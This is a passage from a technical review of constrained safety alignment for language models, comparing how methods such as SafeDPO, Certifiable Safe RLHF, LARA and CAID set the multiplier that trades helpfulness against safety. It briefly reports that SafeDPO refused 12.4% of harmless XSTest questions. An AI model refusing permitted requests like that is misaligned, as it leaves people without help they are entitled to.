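The margin keeps the training signal strong for longer. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, for example, the signal falls to half its maximum only once the log-odds of the safe response have risen by 100. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal solution, while *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, describes it as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Both descriptions can be right, but in a run of finite length Δ still affects how much of the training goes into safety, so it partly acts as a hand-set λ. Safety stayed high for every Δ from 0 to 20, but helpfulness dropped at 50.

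Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B further on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then applied SafeDPO. About 97% of the resulting model's responses were safe according to a public cost model, and 100% according to GPT-4. Across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, 95.5% to 97.9% of responses were safe according to the cost model. Five human annotators judged two responses to each of 100 questions and gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, so the rule did not always hold in practice.

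The same annotators gave SafeDPO a helpfulness score of 0.499, against 0.868 for the starting model and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless but alarmingly worded questions in the XSTest benchmark, while the methods trained with an expected-cost limit refused between 1% and 4%. All of SafeDPO's responses to the 200 harmful XSTest questions were safe. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner, without swapping any, gave only 26.5% safe responses.

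### A fixed penalty that switches off

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, keeps the expected-cost limit but makes the size of λ less critical. Its objective is

E[r] − λ·max(0, E[c] − d)

plus the usual KL penalty. In the ordinary Lagrangian, a model that is already safe gets further credit for becoming safer. Here it gets none, because the penalty is zero once the expected cost is within the limit.

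In theory, this means λ can be set too high without harm. By the same reasoning as in the PD-DPO proof, going over the limit by an amount v can improve the objective by at most λ*v, while the penalty is λv. If λ is greater than λ*, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, so the best model is exactly the solution of the original constrained problem. In optimisation theory, this is called an exact penalty. In the two-response toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, any λ above 1.19 gives the right policy, including λ = 20, which would practically eliminate A in an ordinary Lagrangian.

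The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is weaker than this argument. It bounds the violation by ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible absolute value of a reward. In the toy case, R_max is 1, so the theorem requires λ ≥ 20 to guarantee a violation of at most 0.05. The required λ grows without bound as ε shrinks. The proof leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the best permitted model has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can be negative, the same reasoning needs twice the λ.

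Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, who developed the method, trained with λ = 20, which they chose by trying several values. Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 labeled examples, and it outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The settings list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5. Because a probability can't be negative, no model could meet that limit and the penalty would never switch off. The intended limit is probably 0.4 or 0.5, with the sign reversed.

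The method removes only the update of λ, which takes almost no computation. It does not save any rollouts, because PPO still samples responses from the current model, and whether the penalty applies depends on the average cost of each batch. A full training cycle took about 232 to 240 hours of processor time on A100s.

Switching a fixed penalty on and off also acts as an adaptive multiplier, because the average weight on the cost depends on how often the penalty is on. To hold the toy model at a cost of −0.6, that average must still be 1.19. With λ = 20 and small training steps, the penalty would be on for about 6% of batches. Each batch has only four prompts per processor, so a few harmful responses can switch the penalty on even if the model's true average cost is within the limit.

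This may explain why overestimating λ caused problems in practice. With λ = 30, all responses moved into the safe region, but helpfulness dropped significantly. Under the exact-penalty argument, raising λ from 20 to 30 should not matter if both values are above λ*.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations and had people judge the responses. The prompts came from their own set and from JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

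| Cost model | Treatment of λ | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adaptive | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed, switches off | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed, switches off | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Changing the penalty alone helped by 6 to 11 points, less than changing the cost model alone. On 200 prompts, a difference of 10 points is about twice its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The two cost models may also use different scales, so the same λ could penalize unsafe responses more strongly with one than with the other. The table is good evidence that the combination helps, but weaker evidence that a fixed λ beats an adaptive one.

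### LARA: no training at all

In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), which does not change the model's weights. For each user prompt, the model writes 20 responses, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc (best-of-N selection).

LARA calculates λ instead of setting it by hand. It minimises the same dual function as CAN, using bisection on scored responses from the frozen model. The calibration data are 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training set, with 20 responses each. Chittepu and colleagues then repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of these data, which takes about two minutes, and use the 97.5th percentile of the results as λ. They intend this as a precaution against deployment prompts that differ from the calibration prompts. But resampling only measures how much λ depends on which data happened to be sampled, so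 it cannot show what would happen with types of prompts that are missing from the data.

Twenty responses per prompt would be few for predicting the cost of a trained model, but they suit LARA better. Reweighting 20 stored responses gives an unbiased estimate of the expected cost of a system that draws 20 responses and picks one at random using the same weighting. Best-of-20 always picks the top response, which is nearly the same when β is small. The match depends on using the same number of responses in calibration and deployment, and Chittepu and colleagues warn against using fewer in deployment.

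They tested a range of thresholds on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta:

| Threshold | λ | Measured expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | – |

The search met every feasible limit, usually with about 0.13 to spare, probably in part because the percentile was deliberately set high. Near the lowest cost the frozen model can reach, λ gives almost no control over the cost. Between the last two feasible thresholds, λ increases tenfold and the cost falls by only 0.14.

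On 1,024 test prompts scored by public reward and cost models, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. With GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, the results differed little between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but λ may also have changed the scores more than it changed the actual safety of the responses.

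The same λ can guide methods that adjust each token choice during generation. Chittepu and colleagues call this use a heuristic because the calculation applies to complete responses. LARA moves computation from training to deployment, since each answer requires generating 20 responses and computing two sets of scores.

### When is a hand-set λ good enough?

A hand-set λ is reasonable if the limit is loose. In LARA's test, a developer who needed a cost of −3 could have used λ = 0 without any calculation. Accepting a wide range of costs also makes a hand-set λ more likely to work, but how much it helps depends on β. If any expected cost between −0.6 and 0 is acceptable in the toy case, any λ from 0.5 to 1.19 works at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the range is only 0.5 to 0.57, and a round number would probably fall outside it.

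Sweeping λ is also sensible if each training run takes little compute. The tilted policy's expected cost falls as λ rises, so a developer can use bisection on trained models, much as LARA does on stored scores. Five runs narrow a range of 0 to 4 to an interval about 0.125 wide. These runs must happen one after another, whereas a grid like PD-DPO's λ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 can run in parallel. Either way, the developer must sample from each trained model to measure its cost, but the measurement then reflects any training errors, as it does with C-DPO.

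A near-absolute safety rule is the third case. Suppose the penalty is a fixed amount C for any response labeled unsafe, and zero for any other. Kim and colleagues show that the ideal policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of at most ε for every prompt if

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β·ln[(1 − δ)/δ] + β·ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and δ is the smallest probability of a safe response that the reference model gives for any prompt. With rewards spanning 10 points, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a C of about 10.9 limits unsafe responses to 1 in 100, and raising it to 11.2 limits them to 1 in 1,000. An even higher C does not change how the policy ranks the safe responses, so the developer only needs a rough upper estimate. This makes the labels far more important than the exact penalty, because a harmless answer that is wrongly labeled unsafe disappears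 almost completely.

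## Why can a multiplier that is right on the data be wrong for the trained model?

Even if training produces exactly the tilted policy for the chosen λ, the model can exceed the limit. λ may be slightly wrong, or the cost model may incorrectly score the responses that the new model tends to produce. The fixed data may also contain too few of those responses to reveal the problem.

### How accurate does λ have to be?

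The curvature of the dual function answers this. If λ is too low by a small amount δ, the expected cost ends up too high by about

δ · E_x[Var_λ(c)] / β

where Var_λ(c) is again the variance of the cost among the tilted policy's responses to one prompt. The formula is reliable only for small shifts. With β = 0.1 in the toy case, it predicts that using λ = 0.4 instead of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the cost, but the actual increase is 0.76, because the variance shrinks as the cost approaches its maximum.

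For a real model at β = 0.1, the margins that Huang and colleagues predicted for different values of λ give the slope directly.

| Range of λ | Fall in predicted cost per unit of λ | Error in λ that shifts the cost by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.35 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| 0.35–0.50 | 7.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.90–1.13 | 3.3 | 0.030 |
| 1.25–2.00 | 1.1 | 0.088 |

A developer needs λ accurate to about two decimal places to come within 0.1 of a moderate limit. Under strict limits, the same error in λ has about one-sixth the effect, though the finite sample may exaggerate the difference.

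More samples reduce an error in λ, and a slightly higher λ guards against it. Neither remedy works if the cost model is wrong.

### A rare response that the cost model misjudges

Suppose the toy case has a third response, C, which is very helpful but harmful. The reference model gives it only 1% of the time, and the cost model scores it as harmless. With β = 1 and d = −0.6, the one-time calculation gives λ ≈ 0.82 and the shares in the last column.

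| Response | Reference share | Reward | Learned cost | True cost | Share in the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | −1 | −1 | 38% |
| C | 1% | 4 | −1 | 1 | 42% |

The trained model's expected learned cost is −0.6, exactly at the limit. Its expected true cost is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the reference model, so the trained model is more harmful. The cost model scores 99% of the reference model's responses correctly, so a test on those responses would hardly reveal the fault, but training made C 42 times as common.

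Raising λ does not solve the problem. B and C have the same learned cost, so they stay in the same proportion at every λ. Even as λ grows without bound, the true cost falls only to 0.05. With a correct cost model, λ ≈ 1.36 would meet the limit.

C is an extreme case, but small random errors have a similar effect. Suppose the cost model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s and unrelated to the reward or the true cost. The tilted policy favours responses whose learned cost is too low, so its average learned cost understates the true one by λs²/β. Even if the errors average zero on the reference model's responses, the gap is 1.25 points when λ = 0.5, s = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

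*Certifiable Safe RLHF* traces some of these errors to training the cost model on comparisons. Even if both responses in a pair are harmless, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. The paper's examples include two safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model classed as unsafe. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a Bradley–Terry model can make the gap between two harmless responses arbitrarily small, and the safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF should keep both costs below zero. Errors of this type also make the trained model too cautious, whereas C makes it too harmful.

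### A bound on the damage

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far cost-model errors can push the trained model below its promised margin. Let ĉ be the learned cost, c the true cost and π̂ the tilted policy computed from the learned scores. The size of the cost model's error, ε, comes from pairs of independent reference responses to the same prompt:

ε² = E[ ( (c₁ − ĉ₁) − (c₂ − ĉ₂) )² ]

Using differences means that an error shared by all responses to a prompt does not count, since such an error would not affect the tilted policy. The theorem states that

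E_ref[c] − E_π̂[c] ≥ b − ( √½ + √(½ + D₂) )·ε

where D₂ measures how far π̂ has moved from the reference model. If w = π̂/π_ref is the factor by which training changes a response's probability, then 1 + 2D₂ = E_ref[w²].

To prove this, let u be the cost model's error on a response, c − ĉ, minus its average error on the reference model's responses to the same prompt.

1. The policy π̂ meets the margin on learned costs, so E_ref[ĉ] − E_π̂[ĉ] ≥ b.
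2. Replacing learned costs with true ones changes the left-hand side by E_ref[u] − E_π̂[u]. The average error for each prompt cancels, because both models answer the same prompts.
3. Over reference responses, the average size of u is at most its root mean square, which is ε/√2. The √2 appears because ε compares two responses, each with its own error.
4. The average of u over π̂'s responses equals E_ref[w·u]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most √E_ref[w²]·ε/√2, which is √(½ + D₂)·ε.

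Adding the bounds from steps 3 and 4 gives the theorem.

In the three-response example, ε ≈ 0.28 and D₂ ≈ 8.5. The reference model's learned cost is −0.01, so the limit of −0.6 amounts to a margin of 0.59. The true cost rises by 0.23 instead of falling by 0.59. This shortfall of 0.82 is within the theorem's bound of 1.04.

Huang and colleagues call D₂ the χ² divergence, but that name usually means E_ref[w²] − 1, which is twice D₂. A developer who put the usual value into the formula would get an allowance of 1.38 in this example, which is valid but looser than necessary.

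The published bound can also be tightened. By construction, u averages zero over the reference model's responses, so step 3 is unnecessary and step 4 can use w − 1 in place of w. The shortfall is then at most √D₂·ε, which is 0.820 in the example, where the actual shortfall is 0.819. For a model that training has not changed, this bound is zero, while the published one allows a shortfall of up to 1.4ε.

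The theorem's practical value depends on D₂, which can be enormous when β is small. If the combined scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then E_ref[w²] = exp(s²/β²). For s = 0.3, the tighter bound is about 0.22ε at β = 1 and 64ε at β = 0.1, the β used in Huang and colleagues' main experiments. They note that D₂ is finite if all scores are bounded, but a finite D₂ can still be far too large for the bound to offer any assurance. More preference data helps slowly because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a factor of 64 would take about 4,000 times as many.

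### An assumption that matters for helpfulness

The theorem also assumes that the best policy within the true cost limit would meet the limit on learned costs. Du and colleagues object that this is hard to verify. The assumption is also likely to be false, because the best policy normally has a true cost exactly at the limit, so any overestimate would put it over.

The safety half of the proof doesn't use this assumption. It uses only step 1, which the search for λ ensures on the learned costs. The assumption matters for the other half of the theorem, which limits the loss of helpfulness by comparing π̂ with the true optimum. π̂ is the best policy among those that meet the learned limit, so the comparison works only if the true optimum also meets that limit. In the three-response example, the assumption holds, yet the model badly misses its safety limit.

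In the missing case, the true optimum exceeds the learned limit. The extra loss in the objective is then at most λ times the excess, because λ is the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the limit tightens. Du and colleagues' objection is correct, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee.

### When the data contain too few of the right responses

Poor coverage can give the wrong λ even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose the cost model scores C correctly, but C never appears in the stored sample. The calculation then uses only A and B and returns λ = 1.19, when the right value is 1.36. With λ = 1.19, the tilted policy has a true cost of −0.48, which is 0.12 over the limit. A response with a 1% chance of appearing on each draw is missing from 28% of samples of 128 draws.

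Coverage matters for the scorers as well, because a cost model has little basis for scoring responses unlike any that people compared. Du and colleagues include this effect explicitly in their theorem for PD-DPO, which trains on stored comparisons in every round. Up to constant factors, the violation is at most the sum of

- an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows,
- the error in measuring each model's cost from human labels,
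- α_c · [ U_c(π*) + the average of U_c(π_k) ], and
- (α_r/ρ) · [ U_r(π*) + the average of U_r(π_k) ].

U_c(π) is the average uncertainty about the costs of π's responses, given the harmfulness comparisons, and U_r(π) is its counterpart for the helpfulness comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison gets the highest possible uncertainty. The data must cover both the optimal policy π* and the intermediate models π_k produced during training. Because of the last term, poor helpfulness data can also lead to a safety violation. ρ is the known upper bound on the optimal λ, and multiplying the two coverage terms by ρ gives their contribution to the bound on lost helpfulness.

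The theorem helps identify where errors come from but not how large they are, because the factors α_c and α_r grow with the square root of the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses. For responses of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible responses alone has over 2,300 digits.

As written, the coverage terms also fail to vanish in simple cases. With one prompt and two responses, even unlimited comparisons reduce the uncertainty by only 29%, because comparisons give no information about the common level of the two costs. So for small sets of responses, the formula does not imply Du and colleagues' claim that enough data and coverage bring the violation arbitrarily close to zero. A bound in terms of cost differences could avoid the problem, since PD-DPO trains only on differences.

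PD-DPO updates λ from fresh human labels, which would show that C is harmful. But these labels change only λ, not the comparisons used for training. If those comparisons imply that C is as safe as B, λ rises to its cap and the model still violates the limit.

Du and colleagues' online variant, O-PD-DPO, collects new comparisons in each round and adds them to the training data. It also subtracts a bonus from the preferred response's term in the DPO loss, with a larger bonus for responses that have little coverage. Training has to offset the subtraction by making those responses more probable. The model then produces more of them, people compare them, and the uncertainty falls. In the bound, a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows replaces the four coverage terms.

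O-PD-DPO works by making the model try responses that nobody has judged yet, and these may be harmful. That is acceptable during supervised data collection but not after release. The method also gives up the main advantage of fixed data.

### Lessons from robots and simulated cars

Offline constrained reinforcement learning addresses the same problem in control tasks, where a policy must earn a high reward within a cost limit and the developer has only logged data. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses a loop much like C-DPO's, but estimates each policy's cost from the logs through off-policy evaluation instead of running the policy. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

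Le and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, using about 1,500 logged drives and two limits, one on braking and one on distance from the centre of the lane. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds but then met both limits. They also used another algorithm to train a separate policy for each λ value from their method. Those policies did well on the main objective but not on the limits, and small steps in λ changed the results considerably.

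The curvature formula suggests a reason. Without a KL penalty, the problem behaves as if β were close to zero. In the two-response toy case, the best policy would always give A for λ below 0.5 and always give B above it, so no single λ would produce a cost of −0.6. A mixture that uses the always-A policy 20% of the time would produce that cost. A λ that is right for a mixture can therefore be wrong for a single policy.

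In Le and colleagues' guarantee, the part of the violation that comes from limited data grows with the square root of a concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often any sequence of policies could reach a situation than it appears in the logs. Language models make part of the problem easier, since a whole response counts as one action and the developer knows the reference model's probabilities. But for free text, the worst case over all policies is too large to be useful. If the reference model gives some response once in a billion attempts, a policy that always gives that response does so a billion times as often.

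*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) points out that a loop of this type has to evaluate every intermediate policy, including those that the data do not support. This makes the estimated violations unreliable, and therefore the updates to λ as well. The paper's algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids this step. Under further assumptions about its function classes, the data need to cover only an optimal policy for PDOCRL to return a nearly optimal policy that nearly meets the limits.

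CAN's search has a similar advantage. For a fixed sample, the reweighted cost never rises as λ increases, so the search ends where the estimate crosses the threshold, and only the error at that λ matters. The data therefore need to cover the final tilted policy, but not the policies the search tries along the way.

The closest precedent for CAN is *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which also penalises distance from the logged data, derives a formula for the ideal reweighting and finds λ by minimising a convex function on those data. Lee and colleagues found that a policy whose estimated cost is within the limit can severely violate that limit in the real environment.

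A constraint is harder to satisfy offline than a reward is to maximise. An error in the estimated rewards may do no harm if it leaves the order of the actions unchanged, but a cost limit depends on the actual value, so an error in the estimated cost directly affects the violation.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that choosing a fixed λ would typically require online validation or rollouts. In its tests on a simulated drone, policies with a fixed λ tended either to exceed the cost limit or to lose too much reward. For language models, the formula for the tilted policy makes it possible to choose λ without rollouts. *COptiDICE* also had such a formula but still ran into estimation errors.

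### Planning for a higher cost

Lee and colleagues responded to these errors by constraining an upper bound on the cost instead of the estimate itself. To find the bound, they reweight the logged data to make the policy's cost as high as possible, while keeping the KL divergence from the original data within a limit the developer chooses. A higher limit gives a more cautious λ. This protects against an unlucky sample, but the reweighting can use only what is in the logs, so if C never appears there, its weight stays at zero.

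Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, samples responses during training and requires

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

K depends on the chosen confidence level, the batch size and the number of samples set aside for a later test. With 90% confidence, a batch of 64 and 4,000 test samples, the recommended settings give K ≈ 0.69, so if individual costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average cost has to be about 7 points below the threshold.

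On Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The evidence is thin because each method was run only once per threshold. The learned cost model also determined whether each model passed.

HC-RLHF's extra caution guards against errors from sampling too few responses, but not against errors in the cost model it uses as a judge. In the three-response example, B and C have the same learned cost, so no penalty on the mean or spread of learned costs can distinguish them.

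That requires penalising responses whose scores are uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does this for rewards by penalising departures from the reference model more heavily for prompts and responses where the reward model is less certain. It proves that the resulting policy is less likely to do worse than the reference model.

The same principle could apply to costs. A developer could train several cost models, raise the cost of any response on which they disagree, and compute λ from the adjusted scores. The table shows the result for the three-response example, assuming this adjustment raises C's cost by 1 point, half of the actual error. It also includes a larger KL coefficient, which is a cruder form of caution.

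| Calculation | λ | Share of C | Expected reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost, β = 1 | 0.82 | 42% | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Learned cost, β = 2 | 1.75 | 10% | 0.62 | −0.39 |
| C's cost raised by 1, β = 1 | 1.44 | 18% | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| Correct cost, β = 1 | 1.36 | 6% | 0.37 | −0.60 |

Correcting half of the error removes most of the violation. Doubling β does almost as well and doesn't require knowing which responses are uncertain, but it also restricts the model on prompts where the cost model is reliable. Neither change fully meets the limit. The adjustment also fails if all the cost models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same comparisons. Huang and colleagues leave the problem of making alignment robust to imperfect scorers for future work.

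### What rollouts would fix

Sampling from the model being trained removes the coverage error in λ. Suppose C is missing from the stored data but the cost model would score it correctly. Once the model being trained produces C often, the new samples include it, so the measured cost rises and λ rises from 1.19 towards 1.36.

If the cost model scores C at −1, rollouts do not correct λ. Samples from the trained model have an average learned cost of −0.6 even though 42% of them are C, so λ stays at 0.82. Safe RLHF and C-DPO would therefore produce the same harmful policy as the one-time calculation.

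Samples from the trained model do make the mistake easier for people to find. An annotator who read 20 responses from the reference model would have an 18% chance of seeing C at all, while about eight of 20 responses from the trained model would be C. No λ meets the limit with the old cost model, so the developer then needs to retrain it on the annotator's labels, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, and compute λ again.

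## Does the trained model reach the safety level that the multiplier predicts?

Even with a perfect cost model and plenty of stored responses, the trained network's expected cost can differ from the prediction because DPO only approximates the tilted policy. Generation settings add another difference. Huang and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to 10% of the total probability, while the tilted policy covers every possible response.

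### Why a nearly optimal model can miss the limit

For any model π, the rearrangement that Liu and colleagues used to derive the tilted policy gives

L(π, λ) = D(λ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

If training ends at a value s below the maximum, the network's KL divergence from the tilted policy is therefore s/β. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much two distributions with a given KL divergence can disagree about an average. For costs between −G and G, it gives

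|E_π[c] − E_λ[c]| ≤ G·√(2s/β)

Because of the square root, a tiny loss in the objective can accompany a noticeable error in the expected cost. In the toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, the tilted policy gives A 20% of the time. A network that gives A 25% of the time has an expected cost of −0.5, which is 0.1 over the limit, but its objective is only 0.007 below the maximum. Halving the violation would require reducing that 0.007 gap to about a quarter of its size. A developer who sees the training objective level off therefore can't conclude that the model meets the limit.

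### MoCAN's predictions and measurements

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction directly by training eight MoCAN models, each with a different λ. They measured how much safer each model was than the reference model on held-out prompts, with two responses per prompt. The safety gain is the fall in average cost, so it uses the same units as the margin. They computed the 95% intervals by resampling the test results 1,000 times. The last column compares the midpoint of each interval with the prediction.

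| λ | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) | Midpoint minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | +0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | +0.38 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | +0.41 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | −0.11 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | −0.16 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.20 |

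Two intervals lie entirely above their predictions, and none lies entirely below. The midpoint is slightly below the prediction at λ = 0.75, and it is also below the prediction at the three strictest settings. At λ = 2, the prediction is at the upper end of the interval.

These errors are small when converted into errors in λ. Between λ = 0.5 and 0.75, the predicted gain rises by about 6.5 points per unit of λ, so the surplus at λ = 0.5 is equivalent to setting λ about 0.06 too high. At the strict end, the predicted gain rises by only 1.1 points per unit of λ, so the shortfall of 0.20 is equivalent to setting λ about 0.17 too low.

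From the lowest λ to the highest, the predicted gain rises by 6.8 points and the midpoints of the measured intervals rise by 6.4. The slightly smaller measured rise is what one would expect if DPO stops a little short of the tilted policy. But each λ had only one training run, and the intervals reflect variation between test responses, not between runs, so a second set of eight runs might not show the same pattern.

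The close match also doesn't prove that the networks reached the tilted policy. At strict settings, the prediction probably understates the tilted policy's gain because it uses only 128 stored responses per prompt. If so, a network that matches the prediction falls short of the tilted policy by about as much as the prediction does. The match might then depend on this sample size and training recipe.

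The cost model that set λ also scored the test responses, so the test could not reveal harm that this cost model misses. The test only compared the predicted learned cost with the measured learned cost, and in this experiment the two agreed to within about 0.4 points.

### A bound for networks that can't match the ideal

In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) work out how much is lost when the network can only approximate the ideal policy. They assume that for any policy, some setting of the network's weights gives response probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ν in total on every prompt, and a KL divergence from the reference model that also differs by at most ν.

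Let M be the largest possible size of a reward or of a cost measured from the limit. Replacing the tilted policy with the nearby network then lowers the expected reward by at most Mν, adds at most βν to the KL penalty and worsens the cost term by at most λMν. The best network for this λ does at least as well as the nearby one, so

s ≤ (M + β + λM)·ν

Substituting this into the bound from Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the expected cost. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for the one-shot method, with the largest curvature of the dual function in place of G²/β. Their proof is different and uses how the best achievable objective changes with the threshold.

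The error in the cost therefore shrinks slowly, with the square root of ν. In the toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, a ν of 0.01 allows the cost to be off by 0.30. With scores of up to 20 points, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require a ν of about 3 in 100 million. The theorem shows that the one-shot method approaches the right answer as networks become more expressive, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model is close enough.

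Zhang and colleagues expect ν to be small because very large networks can approximate almost any function and because aligned models stay close to the reference model. However, their experiments trained only small add-on matrices (rank 8), which can represent far fewer policies than the full set of weights.

### Does the theory favour iterating?

The main proposal in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* is to keep updating λ as the network trains. These updates aim to minimise a different dual function, D_p(λ), which is the highest Lagrangian value that any network can reach at each λ. The λ that minimises D_p can differ from the one that minimises D, by an amount that also shrinks with the square root of ν.

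Zhang and colleagues also bound the error for this method, but the bound is looser, so the two theorems alone don't justify iterating. If both methods end with a similar λ, the looser bound is at least twice the one-shot bound because it also includes the possible difference between the two multipliers.

The slope of D_p gives a better reason. Where D_p is smooth, its slope is d − E[c], with E[c] now the expected cost of the best network. The slope is zero at a minimum with λ above zero, so the best network meets the limit exactly, however poorly it approximates the tilted policy. The one-shot λ instead makes the tilted policy meet the limit, so the network misses it by any difference between its expected cost and the tilted policy's.

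Two networks can tie for best at the minimum of D_p, in which case the curve has a kink there. With one safety limit, at least one of the tied networks meets it, but training may produce one that doesn't.

All of this assumes that training finds the best network for each λ. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues allow for noisy cost estimates and imperfect training, and show that the best λ found during the run nearly minimises D_p. Their guarantee applies to the best network for that λ, which may not be the network the run produced. They leave the effect of a finite set of preference pairs to future work.

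### How the iterated method works

The method, constrained alignment via iterative dualization (CAID), starts from the one-shot solution. In the version with reward and cost models, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Compute λ in advance, as CAN does.
2. Relabel the stored pairs at random for the current λ, as MoCAN does, and make one DPO pass over them.
3. Sample 64 responses to each of 600 prompts from the current network, score them, and apply the basic update to λ, including the floor at zero.
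4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until DPO has made four passes.

CAID resembles C-DPO but has a better starting value, random labels and much shorter rounds. A second version of CAID, for developers without scorers, gets its scores the way PeCAN does.

The three updates of λ between the four passes take 115,200 rollouts, nearly twice as many as C-DPO used in its whole run, but the network goes through the training pairs only four times, while C-DPO's 15 rounds allow about 45 passes. Sampling and scoring added 150 minutes, bringing the total to about six hours per model with five A6000 processors for training and three for generation. The one-shot method would take about three and a half hours on the same machines.

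A single pass falls well short of the full maximisation the theory assumes. Each update to λ is therefore based on a network that is still changing, as in Safe RLHF, though λ can oscillate little in only three updates.

### What iterating gained

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the public reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. For each method, they ran four passes of DPO with β = 0.1. The table gives the average improvement over the reference model, with 95% intervals for safety.

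| Margin | One-shot: safety | Iterated: safety | One-shot: helpfulness | Iterated: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.9 | 8.6 |
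| 8 | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The one-shot models fell short of every target margin from 3 to 7, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, and overshot the two strictest. The iterated results for margins of 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Excluding the margin of 4, iterating reduced the average gap to the target from 1.4 points to 0.8.

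In Zhang and colleagues' results for a margin of 9, the iterated model overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot model by 0.6. These figures don't support their conclusion that the iterated method matches all the margins more closely. An overshoot is safe, but it means that λ ended too high or that the network had not yet responded to the last change in λ.

At every margin except 8, the iterated model is both safer and more helpful than its one-shot counterpart. A better λ can't fully explain this improvement, because changing λ trades helpfulness for safety. Either the iterated models moved further from the reference model, or DPO brought them closer to their tilted policies.

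Fresh labels are one possible cause. The iterated method redraws the random labels before each pass, so a pair with a 60% preference for one response can get different labels in different passes. If the one-shot method draws its labels once and reuses them, the network trains on the same winner four times and learns too strong a preference. A developer could test this without rollouts by keeping λ fixed and redrawing the labels before each pass.

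### Two tests of the same method disagree

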